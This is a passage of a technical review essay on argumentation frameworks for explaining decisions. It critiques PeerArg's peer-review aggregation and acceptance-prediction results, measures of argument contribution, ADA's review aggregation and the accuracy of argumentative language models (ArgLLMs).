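The three reviewers disagree sharply about soundness. Soundness supports the decision with a strength of 0.2 on Reviewer 1's graph and 0.4 on Reviewer 3's, but attacks it with a strength of 0.8 on Reviewer 2's. These values mostly cancel out when averaged, leaving an attack of 0.07, the weakest of all the aspects. Reviewer 2 thinks the work is badly unsound, and the programme chair probably ought to find out why, but a chair who looked only at the merged graph would conclude that soundness hardly mattered.

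Novelty and comparison show the same problem in a different way. All three reviewers had the same mild reservation about novelty, at 0.4. Their strengths for comparison were 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1. Both aspects average 0.4 and both attack the decision with 0.2, so the merged graph doesn't show that the reviewers agreed on novelty but disagreed on comparison.

Averaging also includes aspects that a reviewer never mentions, which stay at 0.5, the same score as aspects with evenly matched praise and criticism. Reviewer 2, for example, has 0.5 for impact. If this reviewer said nothing about impact, averaging only the other two scores would give 0.75, and impact would support the decision with a strength of 0.5 instead of 0.33.

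The aspects count twice towards the merged decision. They first determine each reviewer's decision strength, and the average of those strengths is the merged decision's starting score of 0.66. The averaged aspects then raise that score to 0.79. From a neutral starting score, they would give 0.68. A reader who takes the merged decision's strength as a measure of how strongly the reviews favour the paper will therefore overestimate their support.

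The merged graph contains no sentences from the reviews. It can show that soundness counts slightly against the paper, but a reader has to go back to Reviewer 2's own graph to find the text that explains why. Sukpanichnant and colleagues plan to carry the sentences over into the merged graph in future work. PeerArg holds the full list of strengths for each aspect until it averages them, so an interface could easily show much of the disagreement now by printing, for example, "0.6, 0.1, 0.7" next to soundness.

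Voting avoids the double counting and leaves each reviewer's graph as a complete explanation of that reviewer's vote, but the tally doesn't show which aspects of the paper led to the votes. Two reviewers might reject a paper for the same flaw or for unrelated ones, and the tally would be the same.

### Measuring how much each argument contributed

If the merged graph did keep the sentences, it could easily have a hundred nodes, too many for most people to follow. One remedy is to summarise the graph by giving each argument a single number for its contribution to the decision. Kampik and colleagues compare four ways of calculating it:

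- **Removal** is the decision's strength with the argument minus its strength without it.
- **Intrinsic removal** is the same difference after deleting the argument's own attackers and supporters, so that it gets no credit for help from others.
- **Shapley values** come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a payoff among the players. One adds the arguments to the graph in every possible order and averages the change that each argument causes when it arrives.
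- **The gradient** is the rate at which the decision's strength changes as the argument's base score changes slightly.

In one example, arguments a, b and c each have a base score of 0.5. Argument c supports b, and b attacks a, the claim. Under DF-QuAD, c's support raises b's strength to 0.75, and b's attack lowers the claim's strength from 0.5 to 0.125.

| Measure | Contribution of b | Contribution of c |
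|---|---|---|
| Removal | −0.375 | −0.125 |
| Intrinsic removal | −0.25 | −0.125 |
| Shapley value | −0.3125 | −0.0625 |
| Gradient | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Without b, the claim returns to 0.5, so b's removal contribution is −0.375. Part of this is due to c, which strengthens b, so intrinsic removal takes c away first and gives b −0.25. The Shapley value averages b's effect when it arrives before c (−0.25) and after c (−0.375), which gives −0.3125. These measures are all correct but define contribution differently, so b matters five times as much as c by Shapley value, three times as much by removal, and equally by the gradient.

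The gradient and removal also rank the aspects differently on the merged review graph. Deleting soundness would raise the decision from about 0.787 to 0.801, a removal contribution of −0.014, and only clarity has a smaller one. Substance has the largest, at +0.052. But the gradient is −0.215 for soundness and +0.130 for substance, so a small change in the weight of soundness would move the decision more than an equal change in the weight of substance. The supporters are already close to saturation, unlike the attackers. A chair who wants to know what drove the decision would look at substance, while one who wants to know which weights most need checking would look at soundness, novelty and comparison (the last two have gradients of −0.251).

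Either way, the measures leave out part of the effect of soundness in this graph. Deleting soundness from the graph leaves the starting score at 0.66, although soundness had already affected that score through the individual reviews. A full account would require deleting soundness from every review and then repeating the merge.

The measures sometimes differ on whether an argument helped or hurt the claim. In the case described earlier, an argument e supports one argument for the claim and two against it. Its removal contribution is −0.125 and its Shapley value is about −0.083. Its gradient is zero because its base score of 0.5 is exactly the point where its influence turns from negative to positive. Kampik and colleagues also give examples where the Shapley value and the gradient have opposite signs.

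Explanations based on removal or the gradient can also understate redundant arguments. If two full-strength attackers face a neutral claim under DF-QuAD, the claim's strength falls to 0, and it stays there if either attacker is deleted. Both methods therefore give each attacker a contribution of zero, as if neither had caused the fall. Shapley values split the fall equally, at −0.25 each. With ten full-strength supporters under quadratic energy, each has a Shapley value of about 0.05 but a removal contribution of only about 0.001. This matters for reviews because several people often make the same point. If three reviewers all report the same fatal error, a removal-based explanation could list each report as unimportant.

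Shapley values always add up to the total difference between the claim's starting score and its strength, and none of the other three measures guarantees this. In the merged review graph, the removal contributions of the seven aspects add up to about 0.03, although the decision's score rose by 0.12. Calculating Shapley values exactly from the definition requires evaluating every subset of the arguments, which means 128 subsets for seven aspects and more than a billion for 30 sentences, so larger graphs need approximations or shortcuts.

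Kampik and colleagues conclude that no measure meets every reasonable requirement and that the choice should depend on the use. Removal shows an author what would have happened without a particular criticism. Shapley values divide up responsibility for the result, and the gradient shows which scores would change the result most if they were slightly wrong. An explanation that reports "contribution" without naming the measure is hard to interpret.

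The case study is a graph that rates a film, giving it a strength of 0.85. By all four measures, the writing counted against the film, everything else counted for it, and the acting helped most. The other results depend on the measure. By Shapley value, the directing contributed more than either of the two named actors, but by removal it ranks below one and level with the other. The writing has the smallest removal contribution (−0.004) but the largest gradient (−0.21).

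### Film and product reviews with dialogue explanations

The film graph comes from an older line of work on combining reviews. In *Extracting dialogical explanations for review aggregations with argumentative dialogical agents*, Cocarascu, Rago and Toni (2019) set out to replace the Tomatometer, the percentage of critics on the website Rotten Tomatoes who gave a film a positive review. Their system, ADA, builds a QBAF from the critics' reviews, calculates a strength for the film, and answers questions about the result. Rago, Cocarascu and colleagues (2025) returned to this approach in *Argumentative review aggregation and dialogical explanations*, published in *Artificial Intelligence*.

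*ADA-X* (Oksanen, 2020) describes the steps in detail and extends them from films to products on Amazon. ADA starts with a tree of product features. For a camera, these include image quality, lens and battery, with zoom and autofocus below the lens. ADA cuts each review into phrases at words such as "but" and "although", looks for words that name a feature, and scores each phrase from −1 to 1 for sentiment. It discards phrases between −0.6 and 0.6 as neutral and turns the rest into votes. In one example, a reviewer writes that the picture quality was great, although the zoom was not as good as advertised. The phrases score 0.863 and −0.629, which gives a vote for image quality and a vote against zoom. PeerArg's sentiment model labels whole sentences, so it would have given this one a single label.

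Online reviews are short, so ADA infers some of the opinions they leave out. If a reviewer expresses no view of a film's acting but mostly praises individual actors, ADA adds a vote for the acting. The actors are also arguments in the graph that support the acting, so here too the same praise can count twice.

The system explains its ratings through conversation. A user asks why the film *The Post* was highly rated, and the system replies that the acting was great, although the writing was poor. When the user asks about the acting, it answers that Meryl Streep was great. The user then asks what the critics said about Streep, and the system quotes a review, "Streep's hesitations, rue, and ultimate valor are soul-deep". Each question takes the user one level down the tree, ending at a reviewer's own words, so the user doesn't have to read the whole graph. PeerArg's merged graph contains no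 sentences, so it can't be used to quote a reviewer in this way.

These evaluations test something different from PeerArg's, because a film has no correct score, whereas a conference's decision to accept or reject a paper is on record. Cocarascu and colleagues show that ADA's strengths are comparable with the Tomatometer, so the graph adds an explanation while staying close to the simple percentage. Oksanen reports that the explanations improved users' experience of looking through product reviews. This is weak evidence of transparency, because users can like an explanation without understanding how the system combined the reviews. *ADA-X* (2025) presents a later version that finds the features in customer reviews using either BERT, an earlier kind of language model, or a large language model. The paper compares the combined scores with the original Amazon and Disneyland ratings, and uses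 a language model to judge the quality of the extracted features.

ADA handles disagreement much as PeerArg's averaging does. It gives a feature a high base score if its reviews are consistently good or consistently bad, and a low one if they are mixed (Battaglia, Baroni and colleagues, 2025, *Integrating User Preferences into Gradual Bipolar Argumentation for Personalised Decision Support*). A performance that half the critics loved and half hated therefore becomes a weak argument, even though many people would want to know about that split before buying a ticket.

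Battaglia and colleagues let users state which features matter to them, and the system multiplies the base score of each less preferred feature by a discount factor. They tried this on a film for a user who cares more about the writing than the directing and prefers one of the actors to another. With a factor of 0.25, the film's strength under DF-QuAD rose by only 1.6%. The increase was small because ADA's original conversion of votes into base scores gave values around 0.05, too low for the preferences to matter much. With a conversion that made the base scores about ten times larger, the same preferences raised the film's strength by 19.8% under DF-QuAD and by 39.4% under QuAD, the older formula.

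## Did argumentation predict paper acceptance better than a few-shot model?

At a 2024 workshop, Sukpanichnant and colleagues reported that the best overall version of PeerArg scored higher than a few-shot language model on three sets of reviews. The lead was 1.3 percentage points on reviews from a machine-learning conference, 2.7 on reviews from a computational-linguistics conference and 8.6 on reviews from medical journals. However, they compared 24 versions of PeerArg with a single prompt to a small model, so the result is weak evidence about argumentation and language models in general.

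### The scores

Both systems used a 4-bit version of Mistral-7B, which stores each of the model's numbers in less memory at some cost in precision. The reviews came from three datasets:

- **ICLR 2018.** *Peer review analyze* (Ghosal, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,199 reviews of 398 papers submitted to this machine-learning conference. The conference accepted 184 of them and rejected 192, and the authors withdrew the other 22.
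- **ACL 2017.** Kang, Ammar and colleagues (2018), in *A Dataset of Peer Reviews (PeerRead)*, collected 275 reviews of 137 papers from this computational-linguistics conference, which accepted 88 of the papers and rejected 49.
- **Medical journals.** These reviews come from a multidisciplinary collection that Lin, Song and colleagues (2022), in *MOPRD*, built from the journals of the publisher PeerJ.

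The table gives scores, in per cent, for the few-shot model and the four versions of PeerArg that Sukpanichnant and colleagues selected. The ACL reviews appear twice, once without and once with the reviewers' own aspect ratings as base scores.

| System | ICLR | ACL | ACL, with aspect ratings | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot Mistral-7B | 72.5 | 58 | 58 | 59.5 |
| Sentiment base scores, DF-QuAD, five-level majority | 73.82 | 60.74 | 61.87 | 68.09 |
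| Sentiment base scores, DF-QuAD, averaging then DF-QuAD | 74.69 | 66.29 | 52.49 | 68.32 |
| Sentiment base scores, MLP-based, binary majority | 76.64 | 60.91 | 46.94 | 60.12 |
| Base scores of 0.5, DF-QuAD, five-level all-accept | 50.69 | 44.83 | 76.56 | 50.27 |

Sukpanichnant and colleagues call the five-level majority version the best overall. The averaging version scores higher in the three columns without aspect ratings, and it ranks lower overall only because it drops to 52.49% when the ratings are included.

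### Accuracy or macro F1?

PeerArg's scores are probably macro F1, as its chart labels suggest, rather than accuracy, as its captions suggest. The ACL scores can't be accuracy from a single run. With 137 papers, 83 correct predictions give 60.58% and 84 give 61.31%, so the reported 60.91% is impossible. Leaving out some papers wouldn't explain the mismatch, since no total up to 137 allows both 44.83% and 66.29%. Accuracy averaged over several runs would also explain the scores.

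The few-shot model's score appears as a line on the same charts as PeerArg's, which suggests that both use the same measure, but it is labeled only "performance" in the captions. Its figures are too rounded to show which measure was used. If they are accuracies and PeerArg's are macro F1, the two can't be compared directly.

The choice of measure matters most for ACL, where a program that accepts every paper has an accuracy of 64.2%. If the scores are accuracies, this program beats both the few-shot model and the best overall version of PeerArg. If they are macro F1, the program scores 39% and both systems are clearly better.

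### Twenty-four versions and one prompt

The leads on the two conferences are small. If the scores are treated as accuracies, the 1.3-point lead on ICLR is about five papers and the 2.7-point lead on ACL is about four. An accuracy of 72.5% on 376 papers has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, and the margin for ACL is about 8 points. Sukpanichnant and colleagues report no margins of error or significance tests.

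Trying many versions makes a lucky result more likely. If all 24 versions of PeerArg were really no better than the few-shot model on the ICLR reviews, and each made its errors independently, the best of them would still be expected to score about 77%, slightly above the 76.64% that the best version achieved. In practice the versions share sentence labels and make many of the same errors, so luck would add less than this. But the few-shot model had only one prompt, so it had no comparable chance to benefit from luck.

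The medical reviews are a better test because Sukpanichnant and colleagues chose the four versions on the conference reviews before running them on the medical ones. The version that did best on ICLR led the few-shot model by 4.1 points there but by only 0.6 on the medical reviews. The two versions that use DF-QuAD with sentiment scores led by 8.6 and 8.8 points on the medical reviews, which is the strongest evidence for PeerArg in the experiment.

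It is unclear what the systems were predicting. According to Lin and colleagues, PeerJ lets authors publish an accepted paper's full review history. Every paper in the collection was therefore eventually accepted, and Sukpanichnant and colleagues don't explain which ones they counted as rejected. They may have used the editor's decision in an earlier round, such as a request for major revisions, but predicting that decision is a different task from predicting a conference's final decision. They also don't state how many medical papers they tested.

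The few-shot model may have had a further disadvantage because all four of its solved examples came from the two computer-science datasets. PeerArg's seven aspects came from a computational-linguistics conference, so neither system was designed for medicine.

### The reviewers' own ratings

PeerArg scored 76.56% on ACL, 18.6 points above the few-shot model, but it relied on information that the few-shot model probably did not have. ACL reviewers rated each aspect of a paper from 1 to 5, and PeerArg used these ratings as the aspects' base scores. The few-shot prompt, as Sukpanichnant and colleagues describe it, contains only the text of the reviews. A fair comparison would add the ratings to the prompt.

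The same version scores 44.83% without the ratings, and two of the others fall below the few-shot model when the ratings are added. One likely reason is that ACL reviewers were generous. Kang and colleagues report average ratings from 3.2 for impact to 4.9 for appropriateness, all above the midpoint of 3. Most aspects would then start out supporting acceptance, and only a strict rule such as all-accept would reject many papers. Without the ratings, the strict rule probably rejects too many.

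PeerArg's formula also treats the seven aspects alike and cannot learn which ones matter most to reviewers. Kang and colleagues compared the ACL reviewers' aspect ratings with their overall recommendations and found correlations of 0.59 for substance, 0.42 for clarity and only 0.01 for soundness. An editor might well prefer equal treatment to a system that learns to ignore soundness, but equal treatment could make predictions of actual decisions less accurate.

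### Did the graph improve the predictions?

Both systems rely on Mistral-7B, so the experiment doesn't compare argumentation with a language model. The few-shot model needs one request per paper. PeerArg needs about 43 for an average ICLR paper, one for each sentence, and also uses a separate sentiment model. PeerArg's lead could come from the smaller tasks or the extra model, without any contribution from the graph.

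A simple control would count the positive and negative sentences in each review and take a vote across the reviews, without using aspects or gradual semantics. Sukpanichnant and colleagues did not report such a test. They also did not report how often PeerArg assigned sentences the correct aspect or sentiment, although the ICLR dataset includes human annotations of both. Running PeerArg on those annotations would show how many of its errors come from misclassified sentences and how many come from the formula applied to them.

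Sentiment is a doubtful basis for attacks and supports. *Decoupling Scores and Text* (Wen, 2026) found more positive than negative wording even in the reviews of rejected ICLR papers, and attributes this to politeness. *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (Jung, Pyeon and colleagues, 2025) examined borderline ICLR papers, with average ratings between 5 and 6. The conference accepted 35.4% of those with mainly positive comments, 32.6% with mainly neutral comments and 18.8% with mainly negative comments. Criticism was therefore much more informative than praise, but PeerArg treats a positive sentence and a negative one as equal and opposite if they have the same base score.

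### How well do plain predictors do now?

Later studies have tested much stronger models, though not on PeerArg's datasets. Wen used about 30,000 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2025 and tested predictions on the 2025 papers. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each predicted 72% to 78% of decisions correctly, depending on which parts of the review text they received. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 76% to 81% and did best when given only the weaknesses that reviewers listed. Wen gave none of these models solved examples. Their scores are all whole percentages, unlike those of the other methods, so Wen may have tested them on a smaller sample.

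The numerical ratings were much more informative than the text. Accepting every paper with an average rating above 5.8 gave the right decision 90.65% of the time, and the best trained model reached 91%. The rating rule is easy to check and uses no argumentation framework, yet it was more accurate than GPT-5, which reached 86% with the same ratings.

Part of the ratings' advantage comes from their timing. Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues (2025) explain in *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* that the conference's website shows only the final ratings, which reviewers may have changed after reading the authors' replies. In 2025, ICLR accepted 55.7% of the papers whose average rating rose during this stage and 7.8% of those whose rating stayed the same. A rule that used only the initial ratings would probably predict acceptance less accurately.

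Predicting a decision without any reviews is harder. In *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained a model on images of papers' pages. It reached 68.3% accuracy on ICLR papers from 2025 and 2026, compared with 63% to 65% for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Konan and colleagues estimate from an earlier experiment with two committees that even an ideal predictor would reach only about 80% on a balanced test, because committees are inconsistent. This estimate doesn't apply to systems that read the reviews, because reviews show what the actual committee thought.

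| Information | Predictor | Accuracy | Rejecting every paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final ratings (Wen) | Average above 5.8 | 90.65% | 68% |
| Final ratings (Wen) | GPT-5 | 86% | 68% |
| Review text (Wen) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76–81% | 68% |
| Review text (Wen) | GPT-5 | 72–78% | 68% |
| Paper only (Konan and colleagues) | Trained vision model | 68.3% | 50% |
| Paper only (Konan and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 63–64% | 50% |

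These figures don't show that a newer model would beat PeerArg's 73.82% on ICLR 2018. About half of the papers in that dataset were accepted, compared with 32% in Wen's 2025 test set, where a program that rejects everything scores 68%. GPT-5's 72% to 78% is therefore less impressive than it looks beside PeerArg's score. A fair comparison would require running both systems on the same reviews.

### What a better test would include

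The experiment shows that designers can put an argumentation framework between a small language model and the final decision without an obvious loss of accuracy, if they choose the right configuration. With a poor configuration, PeerArg's score falls to about 50% or less. The framework may also have improved accuracy on the medical reviews, but the unclear labels make this hard to judge.

The most important missing comparison is with a stronger few-shot model. That model should have several prompts to choose from and an adjustable threshold. Konan and colleagues found that GPT predicted rejection much more often than acceptance under its default threshold, and that adjusting the threshold on a small separate sample generally improved the accuracy of the models they tested. Mistral's one-word answer could be adjusted similarly by comparing the probabilities it gives to "accept" and "reject".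 PeerArg should use the same newer model to sort its sentences, so that any remaining difference comes from the method.

Sukpanichnant and colleagues also describe PeerArg as more transparent than the few-shot model, but they did not test its explanations on readers and leave explainability to future work. A test could give programme chairs the reviews with either PeerArg's graph or a one-word prediction, and measure how often and how quickly they notice a wrong prediction. Papers with conflicting reviews would be especially useful test cases. In Wen's study, accuracy fell to about 50% on these papers, and many of the hardest had mostly favourable ratings and one very low one. A graph that led the chair to the objection behind the low rating could be useful even if PeerArg's prediction was wrong.

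## What happens to accuracy when a language model writes and scores the arguments?

In an ArgLLM, the language model writes and scores the arguments, whereas PeerArg takes its arguments from human reviewers. Freedman and colleagues (AAAI 2025) compared ArgLLMs with direct answers from the same models. ArgLLMs were about as accurate as direct answers when the claim's starting score was the model's own estimate of whether the claim was true. When the claim started at a neutral 0.5, so that the result depended only on the arguments, accuracy was about six percentage points lower.

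### From a claim to a verdict

The model first receives a prompt for "a single short argument" supporting the claim, then a prompt for one attacking the claim. It may reply "N/A" if it has no valid and convincing argument.

The model then scores each argument from 0% to 100% in a separate request. The prompt contains the argument and the claim, but not the opposing argument. This single score covers both whether the argument is correct and how well it supports or refutes the claim. The prompt encourages moderate scores when the model is unsure.

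The claim's starting score is either 0.5 or the model's stated confidence that the claim is correct. DF-QuAD and the usual threshold of 0.5 then turn the three numbers into a verdict.

In the Kepler example from the first section, the supporter scores 0.85 and the attacker 0.70, so the aggregate is 0.15. With a neutral starting score of 0.5, the claim would reach 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.575. The published strength is 0.75, which requires a starting score of about 0.71. Most of the margin above 0.5 therefore comes from the starting score, which is the model's own estimate, and the arguments add only about 0.04.

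An optional second layer gives each of the two arguments its own supporter and attacker, making seven nodes including the claim. A direct answer takes one request to the model. With a neutral start, one layer of arguments takes four requests and two layers take twelve. An estimated start adds one more.

### The experiment

Freedman and colleagues turned questions and answers from three existing datasets into claims, using language models for the rewriting and checking the results by hand. Each test set had 250 true and 250 false claims:

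- **TruthfulClaim** covers common misconceptions.
- **StrategyClaim** has claims that take some reasoning to check.
- **MedClaim** comes from medical board exams and includes background information that the model may assume is true.

They tested seven models, five with public weights (Mistral, Mixtral, Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B) and two from OpenAI (GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o mini). They also tested the larger GPT-4o, but only on MedClaim. No model could look anything up, so every argument came from what the model had learned in training, apart from the medical background information.

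There were three baselines. In the direct baseline, the model labels the claim true or false. In the confidence baseline, it outputs a number from 0 to 100, and anything above 50 counts as "true". In the chain-of-thought baseline, it reasons step by step, then gets that reasoning back in a new prompt and gives the verdict.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for four combinations of model and dataset, and the average over the seven main models and three datasets.

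| Method | Mixtral, TruthfulClaim | GPT-3.5-turbo, StrategyClaim | GPT-4o mini, MedClaim | GPT-4o, MedClaim | Average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 77 | 73 | 74 | 85 | 66.4 |
| Stated confidence | 77 | 70 | 71 | 82 | 65.7 |
| Chain-of-thought | 76 | 72 | 72 | 85 | 68.1 |
| ArgLLM, neutral start, one layer | 72 | 56 | 62 | 74 | 60.4 |
| ArgLLM, neutral start, two layers | 72 | 57 | 65 | 76 | 61.6 |
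| ArgLLM, estimated start, one layer | 81 | 70 | 71 | 83 | 66.0 |
| ArgLLM, estimated start, two layers | 78 | 67 | 71 | 80 | 65.4 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform comparably with chain-of-thought and that the added transparency does not reduce accuracy. This is roughly right for the versions that start with an estimated score for the claim. With one layer of arguments, these versions are about one percentage point more accurate than direct answers on TruthfulClaim and about two points less accurate on MedClaim. They trail chain-of-thought by about two points overall. A single result on 500 claims has a margin of error of about four points, so GPT-4o's 83% with an ArgLLM is not clearly worse than its 85% with a direct answer.

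The conclusion does not hold for a neutral start. The one-layer version was less accurate than a direct answer in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset. (The exception was Gemma 7B on StrategyClaim, at 56% against 55%.)

The average also hides larger losses among the stronger models. GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemma 2 gave the most accurate direct answers and lost the most accuracy, at 9.0, 12.7 and 6.7 points respectively. Gemma 7B lost only 0.3 points, but its direct answers were right just 57% of the time, so it had little accuracy to lose. GPT-4o lost 11 points on MedClaim, and a newer model lost almost nine in a 2026 retest on debates by Han and colleagues, which a later section covers.

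### The model's own estimate does most of the work

The prompt for the estimated starting score is nearly identical to the prompt for the confidence baseline. The two methods therefore differ only in the arguments, which makes this the most informative comparison in the experiment. Average accuracy is 65.7% with stated confidence alone and 66.0% with one layer of arguments added. The arguments improved accuracy in nine of the 21 combinations, reduced it in six and left it unchanged in six. The largest gain was four points, for Mixtral on TruthfulClaim, and the largest loss was also four points, for Mistral on MedClaim.

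The formula helps explain why the arguments change so little. If the model is 80% confident that a claim is true, DF-QuAD returns "false" only when the attacking argument scores at least 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 0.375 higher than the supporting one, for example 0.90 against 0.525. At 90% confidence the required gap is about 0.44, and at 60% it is about 0.17. The arguments can therefore overturn an estimate near 50% fairly easily, but a confident one only if the model scores the two sides very differently.

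With a neutral start and one layer of arguments, the claim is "true" if the supporter scores higher than the attacker and "false" otherwise, including when the scores are equal. The choice of formula doesn't change this result. When Freedman and colleagues repeated the calculation with quadratic energy instead of DF-QuAD, all 21 accuracies were the same. For the other three versions, they describe quadratic energy as slightly worse than DF-QuAD, but its average accuracies over the seven models are 0.1 to 0.5 points higher.

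This creates a conflict between accuracy and transparency. If the claim starts with a neutral score, a reader can trace the whole verdict to the written arguments and their scores. If the language model estimates the starting score instead, that estimate usually determines the verdict, and the model gives no reasons for it. The graph therefore matches the accuracy of a direct answer only when it includes something very close to a direct answer.

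The six-point loss may partly reflect how the researchers chose their prompts. In a pilot study with Mistral and Mixtral, they tried three prompts for writing arguments and three for scoring them. Of the nine pairs, the one they selected ranked first with an estimated start, at 67.5%, but fourth with a neutral start, at 61.3%. Another pair reached 63.8% with a neutral start, using a different writing prompt and a scoring prompt that asked for a quality score based on factuality, relevance and effectiveness.

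Memorised answers could also widen the gap. The claims come from popular question sets that the models may have seen in training. Having seen them would probably help a model answer directly more than it would help it compare two arguments it has just written. Testing the models on claims that are newer than the models would help to settle this.

One flaw in the original prompt had little effect on the results. The instruction for generating an attack was to write one only if there was some probability that the claim was true. A model that rated a claim as certainly false could therefore reply "N/A" and leave it without an attacker. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, corrected this wording and ran Gemma 2 and GPT-4o mini on the same claims. With the original scoring method, all 24 of their results for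 these two models are within three points of the earlier ones.

### One argument on each side

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* notes that ArgLLMs allow at most one supporter and one attacker for each argument. A claim with ten good reasons behind it and one weak objection therefore enters the graph with one supporter and one attacker. Neither the number of reasons on each side nor a strong reason that the model did not write can affect the verdict, so a single poor argument can decide it.

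A second layer does not solve this, because it adds replies to the existing arguments without adding new reasons for or against the claim. It raised average accuracy by 1.1 points with a neutral start and lowered it by 0.6 points with an estimated start. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern, with changes of +0.4 and −0.3 points when the model scored its own arguments.

The second layer changes a first-layer argument's score according to the difference between the scores of the reply supporting it and the reply attacking it. If these replies score 0.8 and 0.75, an argument at 0.85 rises only to 0.8575. If the Kepler claim starts at a neutral score, reversing the verdict by weakening only its supporting argument would require the reply attacking that argument to outscore the reply defending it by about 0.18. If the claim starts at an estimated score of 0.71, the gap would have to be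 about 0.52.

The same model also writes the replies, without any new information. If a common misconception affects how it writes and scores the first two arguments, the same misconception will probably affect how it scores the replies. A second layer would be more useful if someone else wrote it, or if the model could consult a source.

Later systems allow more arguments. ArgLLM-App, by Dejl and colleagues, lets users choose how many the model writes on each side, and Freedman and colleagues (2026) use a single layer with any number on each side. The extra arguments may have helped, but before any training, Freedman and colleagues' graph was still less accurate than a direct answer. They tested Qwen3-8B on 750 claims that could be true, false or uncertain, so guessing would be right a third of the time. When the claim started with a neutral score and the model scored the arguments, the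 graph was 58.5% accurate, compared with 63.5% for a direct answer. On 1,746 real-world claims from the fact-checking dataset AVeriTeC, balanced accuracy was 40.6% with the graph and 45.4% without it.

The 2026 study also includes a control that gives every argument a base score of 0.5, so the verdict depends only on how many arguments the model wrote on each side. This version reached 55.5% accuracy on the first dataset and 40.5% on AVeriTeC. Using the model's own scores added three points on one dataset and almost nothing on the other, which suggests that scoring is a weak point of the method.

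### Is asking for a number good enough?

Asking a model to score its own argument seems crude, and researchers have developed more elaborate ways to measure a model's uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues compared four methods in ArgLLMs, using Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o mini:

- **Direct prompting** asks for a percentage, as in the original ArgLLMs.
- **Semantic entropy** has the model write ten versions of its response and groups them by meaning. The more evenly the versions are spread over different meanings, the lower the score.
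- **Eccentricity** uses a separate language classifier to estimate how far each version implies the others, and measures how widely they scatter around their centre.
- **LUQ**, short for long-text uncertainty quantification, uses a similar classifier to check whether the versions imply or contradict one another, and averages the results over all pairs.

The last three methods do not produce scores on a suitable scale, so Zhou and colleagues sorted each method's results into 20 bins and mapped the bins to values from 0 to 1. The three datasets, three models, two depths and two kinds of starting score gave 36 configurations, each with 500 claims. The researchers could run semantic entropy in only 24 of them because it needs internal probabilities that they could not get from GPT-4o mini.

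Direct prompting was the most accurate method in 25 of the 36 configurations, including one tie. In the other 11, it was not significantly worse than the best method. LUQ came first in ten configurations, and semantic entropy and eccentricity in one each. Direct prompting led the next best method by as much as 14.6 points and never trailed the best method by more than 2.8. It also takes much less computation, since the other methods need ten samples for each argument and a second model to compare them.

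The table averages accuracy, in per cent, over the datasets, models and depths.

| Source of the arguments' scores | Neutral start | Estimated start |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 64.4 | 68.3 |
| LUQ | 57.4 | 67.2 |
| Eccentricity | 50.8 | 64.4 |
| Semantic entropy (two models) | 54.3 | 63.7 |

On the two models that semantic entropy could use, direct prompting averaged 62.2% with a neutral start and 64.6% with an estimated one.

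When eccentricity is used to score the arguments, accuracy is no better than chance with a neutral starting score, but reaches 64.4% with an estimated one. The estimated score raises accuracy because it always comes from asking the model, whichever method scores the arguments. A developer who saw only the 64.4% figure could wrongly conclude that the arguments had improved accuracy.

In the two studies combined, Gemma 2 and GPT-4o mini averaged 71.2% accuracy with stated confidence and no arguments. On the same claims, they averaged 71.6% with one layer of arguments and prompted scores, and 66.4% with one layer and eccentricity scores. Adding arguments therefore left accuracy about the same when the scores were good, and reduced it by almost five points when they were uninformative.

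Sampling methods may do badly here because they measure consistency, not quality. A model can write the same bad argument ten times, especially if the argument repeats a popular myth, and it can write ten different arguments for a true claim that has many good reasons behind it. Zhou and colleagues give a related explanation, that agreement in meaning is harder to detect in long and contentious texts. They also acknowledge that sorting scores into bins probably put the other methods at a disadvantage. The models were small, and each configuration ran only once.

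The study also evaluated the claims' final strengths with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the strength and the correct answer, counted as 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". Lower is better. Direct prompting had the best Brier score in 18 configurations, more than any other method. But higher accuracy did not always mean a better Brier score. With one layer and prompted scores, the estimated start made Llama 3.1 more accurate on all three datasets but worsened all three Brier scores to between 0.253 and 0.324, above the 0.25 that a system would get by always returning 0.5.

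### How well can a model judge an argument?

Prompted scores may still be poor, even though they did better than three alternatives. *ArgBench* (2026) tests five argumentation skills across 46 tasks and finds that language models have the most trouble judging the quality of arguments. Chain-of-thought prompting worked best on these tasks, but the ArgLLM prompt asks for a number straight away.

Another approach is to ask language models which of two arguments is better. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) used many such comparisons to rank arguments with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each argument's strength from its wins and losses. The best rankings correlated moderately with human ones (0.33 to 0.48, depending on the measure).

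Freedman and colleagues did not compare their argument scores with human ratings, because they expect people to disagree widely about the strength of a single argument. Instead, they judged the scores by the accuracy of the final verdicts. That is reasonable when the claim starts with a neutral score, but when its starting score is estimated, the verdict is weak evidence about the argument scores, as the eccentricity results show.

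Their 2026 study does test the scores directly. Untrained Qwen3-8B was good at ranking sets of four arguments that GPT-5 had written in descending order of quality, with a rank correlation of 0.878, where 1 is a perfect match. It was less steady when GPT-5 reworded an argument without changing its meaning. The scores had an average variance of 0.013, which corresponds to a typical deviation of about 0.11. In a graph with one argument on each side, that could easily reverse a close verdict. The supporter and attacker in the Kepler example are only 0.15 apart. (A later section covers models trained to give better scores.)

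Broader research on stated confidence also gives reason for caution. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that broad evaluations have found systematic overconfidence, large effects from prompt wording and no method that is best in every setting. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) compares stated confidence with the probability a model internally assigns to its answer. Earlier studies disagree about which is more reliable, and the paper shows that the result can depend on the measurement method, even when the answers are identical. The success of direct prompting in ArgLLMs may therefore not carry over to other models, prompts or tasks.

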